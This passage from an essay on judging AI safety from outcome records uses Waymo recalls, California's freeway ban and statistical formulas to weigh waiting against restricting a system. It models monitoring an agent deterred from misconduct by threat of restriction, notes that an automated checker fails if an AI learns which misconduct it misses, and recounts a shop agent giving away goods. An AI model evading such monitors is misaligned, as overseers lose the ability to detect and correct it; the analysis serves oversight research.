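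This sharing also means that the cars fail together. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists all 3,871 cars as having the defect. The seven cars therefore shared one flaw, whereas the same mistake by seven human drivers on the same day would be seven separate lapses.

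Clean results overlap in the same way. If tasks come in groups of *m* that share the same conditions, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, then *n* tasks are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating the average failure rate. With 3,000 tasks in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 770. Even this is optimistic if the system has a flaw that only an unusual situation triggers. A fleet that never meets a closed lane can drive forever without showing whether it would enter one.

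An AI system's past record becomes outdated when its software is updated. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. In one case, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November, a period of 11 weeks. A perfect record with school buses before 20 August would not have ruled out the fault in the later software. Eleven weeks is also less than the four months that the larger fleet would need to match Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so a version can be replaced before anyone has enough data on rare harms to judge it.

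Azevedo models staleness by letting old results lose relevance at a steady rate while new ones come in. When ten new observations arrive in the time it takes to lose two, a system with a true success rate of 80 percent never has a measured rate above 67 percent if missing evidence counts against it, or above 75 percent if missing evidence counts as even odds. More observations per version or less frequent updates would close the gap, but waiting longer would not.

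An AI agent's results can change when its work changes, even if its software stays the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a shop-running agent based on Anthropic's Claude. After the agent lost money on its first attempt, Anthropic added better models and tools and a second agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then ran a vending machine at *The Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only one case, and the losses were small, but it shows that a good record with one group of customers may reveal little about how a system will do with another. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act relies on an unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is shaky for agents.

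### Waymo's average and California's ban

Waymo has the best public outcome record of any AI system whose mistakes can kill people, or at least the easiest to check. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or roughly 183 crashes instead of 1,024. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower.

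Chance can't explain a difference of that size. If those are the true rates, Wald's test would need only about 1.4 million miles to tell them apart with 5 percent error rates. Bias is the more plausible worry, because the company did the analysis itself and had to adjust the human figures for unreported injuries and for where its cars drive.

An outside study supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute that US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After excluding duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a person to report to the police, it found 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers have, and 81 percent fewer with injuries. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

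The study could cover only Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. They have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A count of incidents involving AI agents is similarly hard to interpret without the total number of runs. Even at a rate of one serious breach per 100 million runs, a billion runs would produce about ten.

Waymo reports that it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone. Its total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths and the cars' safety doesn't change over those miles.

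Waymo's trouble on freeways began while these averages were still excellent. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. The company restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and lifted the restriction. After the seven cars went between the cones in May, it restricted freeway driving again. According to the recall report, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize construction zones, or both. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

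In November, three Waymo cars again entered a construction closure, this time on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering active construction zones after earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't require (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

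The 82 percent figure is not a good argument against this ban. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car speeds through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Finally, it combines every software release to date, while the department had to decide about the release now on the road.

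An average can also hide a serious local problem, even when it covers the right roads. Suppose one mile in a thousand runs through a construction zone, and the cars crash there at 20 times the human rate. If they have 82 percent fewer crashes than human drivers everywhere else, their overall reduction is still 80 percent, so hardly anyone except the people working in those zones would notice the problem.

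The case for restriction rests on different evidence. The cars shared a known type of fault, which came back after a software fix and endangered people standing on the road. The order also applies only where the fault matters. Taking every Waymo car off city streets would be much harder to justify because, by Waymo's own rates, average human drivers would have about 31 more injury crashes for every 10 million miles.

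A critic of the ban could fairly reply that no one outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles the cars drove without incident, or how often human drivers mistakenly drive into closed lanes. The ban might even cause injuries if people who would have taken a driverless taxi on the freeway now drive themselves. Those numbers would be useful in deciding how long the restriction should last, but their absence is a weaker objection to imposing it, since the department had already seen one repair fail.

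Waymo will struggle to prove from outcomes that its next repair has worked. Suppose construction-zone incidents used to happen once a month on average. By the rule of three, Waymo would need three months without an incident to be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen at all, and six to be as confident that it has halved. The November incidents came about four and a half months after freeway service resumed. Waymo also can't build up a clean record on California's freeways while the ban lasts, because the order covers testing as well as passenger service. It will have to rely mostly on other evidence to convince the department that it has fixed the fault.

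### How long to wait before acting

A developer who waits for a longer record makes fewer mistakes but acts later. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, a mathematical paper about comparing sources of information, gives a small model of this trade-off for monitoring an AI agent. The overseer reviews *n* tasks at a time and restricts the agent if a warning signal appears anywhere in the block. For one kind of misconduct, the threat of restriction deters the agent only if its gain is no more than

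*δ*<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − (3/5)<sup>*n*</sup>) × its loss from restriction.

The term in brackets is the chance of a warning, which rises with the length of the block, while the discount factor *δ*<sup>*n*</sup> falls because restriction comes later. If *δ* is 0.95, the product is 0.38 for a single task, peaks at 0.71 for a block of five and drops to 0.60 for ten.

The trade-off is real, but the formula leaves out honest agents. In Liu's example, an honest agent sets off the warning half the time on any one task. With a block of five, the rule restricts 97 percent of honest agents and 92 percent of agents engaged in this misconduct. It would not deter the misconduct, because deterrence depends on the difference between the two restriction rates, as it did in the earlier contracts.

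The running example includes that difference. A sound system has a bad result on 10 percent of tasks and a faulty system on 30 percent, and the overseer restricts the system after any bad result in the block. The last column shows the difference multiplied by 0.95 for each task she waits.

| Tasks in the block | Sound systems restricted | Faulty systems restricted | Difference | Difference after discounting |
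|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 19 |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 32 points | 29 |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points | 34 |
| 6 | 47% | 88% | 41 points | 30 |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 32 points | 19 |

Four tasks is the best length for this rule, although at that length it restricts a third of sound systems. If she waits for ten tasks and restricts only after three or more bad results, the discounted difference is almost the same, at 33, and she restricts only 7 percent of sound systems. The choice depends on which mistake is worse.

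Let *H* be the harm from leaving a faulty system in service and *C* the benefit lost by restricting a sound one. Restriction is worth it when the probability that the system is faulty exceeds

*C*/(*C* + *H*).

If missed harm and needless action are equally bad, the developer should act when she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system has a problem. If missed harm is nine times as bad, she should act at 10 percent. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that a system fails on 2 tasks in 1,000 instead of 1. Each failure doubles the odds that the system has the higher failure rate, so in a short record she needs seven failures to pass 50 percent but only four to pass 10 percent.

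Reversible restrictions lower *C*. A developer can restore the old version of a model exactly as it was, while a fired worker may never come back. A developer can also give an AI system a smaller job instead of withdrawing it, as an employer can with an employee. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo, describes a freeway restriction as the interim step while the company worked on its repair. If that restriction had turned out to be unnecessary, Waymo would have lost the 37 days of freeway rides it covered and kept its city business.

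Restoring a system doesn't undo the losses of customers who depended on it, and a hospital or a power grid may not be able to manage without it for 37 days. In those cases *C* can be larger than *H*, and the developer should want more evidence before she acts.

Restricting service and continuing it also tend to hurt different people. Waymo loses fares when it stays off freeways, while construction workers bear much of the risk when it drives on them. A company that weighs only its own losses will wait too long to restrict service, which is a reason to give a regulator the power to step in. Waymo did restrict itself twice before California acted, though the prospect of a regulator's order may have contributed.

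Sometimes one event is enough to reveal a flaw in an AI system. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* starts on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mile-an-hour limit. The recall applies to cars as they were before operational changes that Waymo made the same day. Waiting for a statistically significant number of floods would have been pointless. If engineers can see from a single run that the software would do the same thing next time, they learn more from that run than from thousands of dry miles.

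### Looking at the process instead

An outcome record shows what happened, but inspecting the AI system can also show why. An inspector might read the log of a run, replay it with one detail changed, or put the system in a simulated version of a rare situation. These checks can reveal misconduct that didn't affect the result and so doesn't appear in the outcome record.

Inspection can also supply evidence about harms too rare to count. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in simulation in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This test didn't require waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. However, the result depends on how accurate the simulation is, and because these were crashes that human drivers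 cause, they wouldn't reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, to decide whether a new release is ready, and uses crash data as a check afterward. This order makes sense for a system that changes often, because the safety case can cover the new release, while the crash data mostly come from older ones.

A developer can't read every log by hand at the scale of modern AI use, so she has to filter them first. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 involves misconduct, and an automated checker catches half of these runs and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In a million runs, it correctly flags about 500 and wrongly flags about 1,000. Two thirds of the flags are false, but people now have 1,500 runs to read instead of a million. The checker also misses about 500 runs with misconduct. If it misses them at random, the developer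 can adjust for this, and would need about 6,000 checked runs with no misconduct found to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. That adjustment doesn't work if the AI system has learned which kinds of misconduct the checker misses.

An outcome record is better for finding faults that nobody thought to look for. The Phoenix cars drove past the ramp closure signs without recognizing them, so the software's account of the scene may have shown an open road. If so, an inspector who trusted that account would have found nothing odd. The error could be seen only by comparing where a car had gone with a list of closed ramps.
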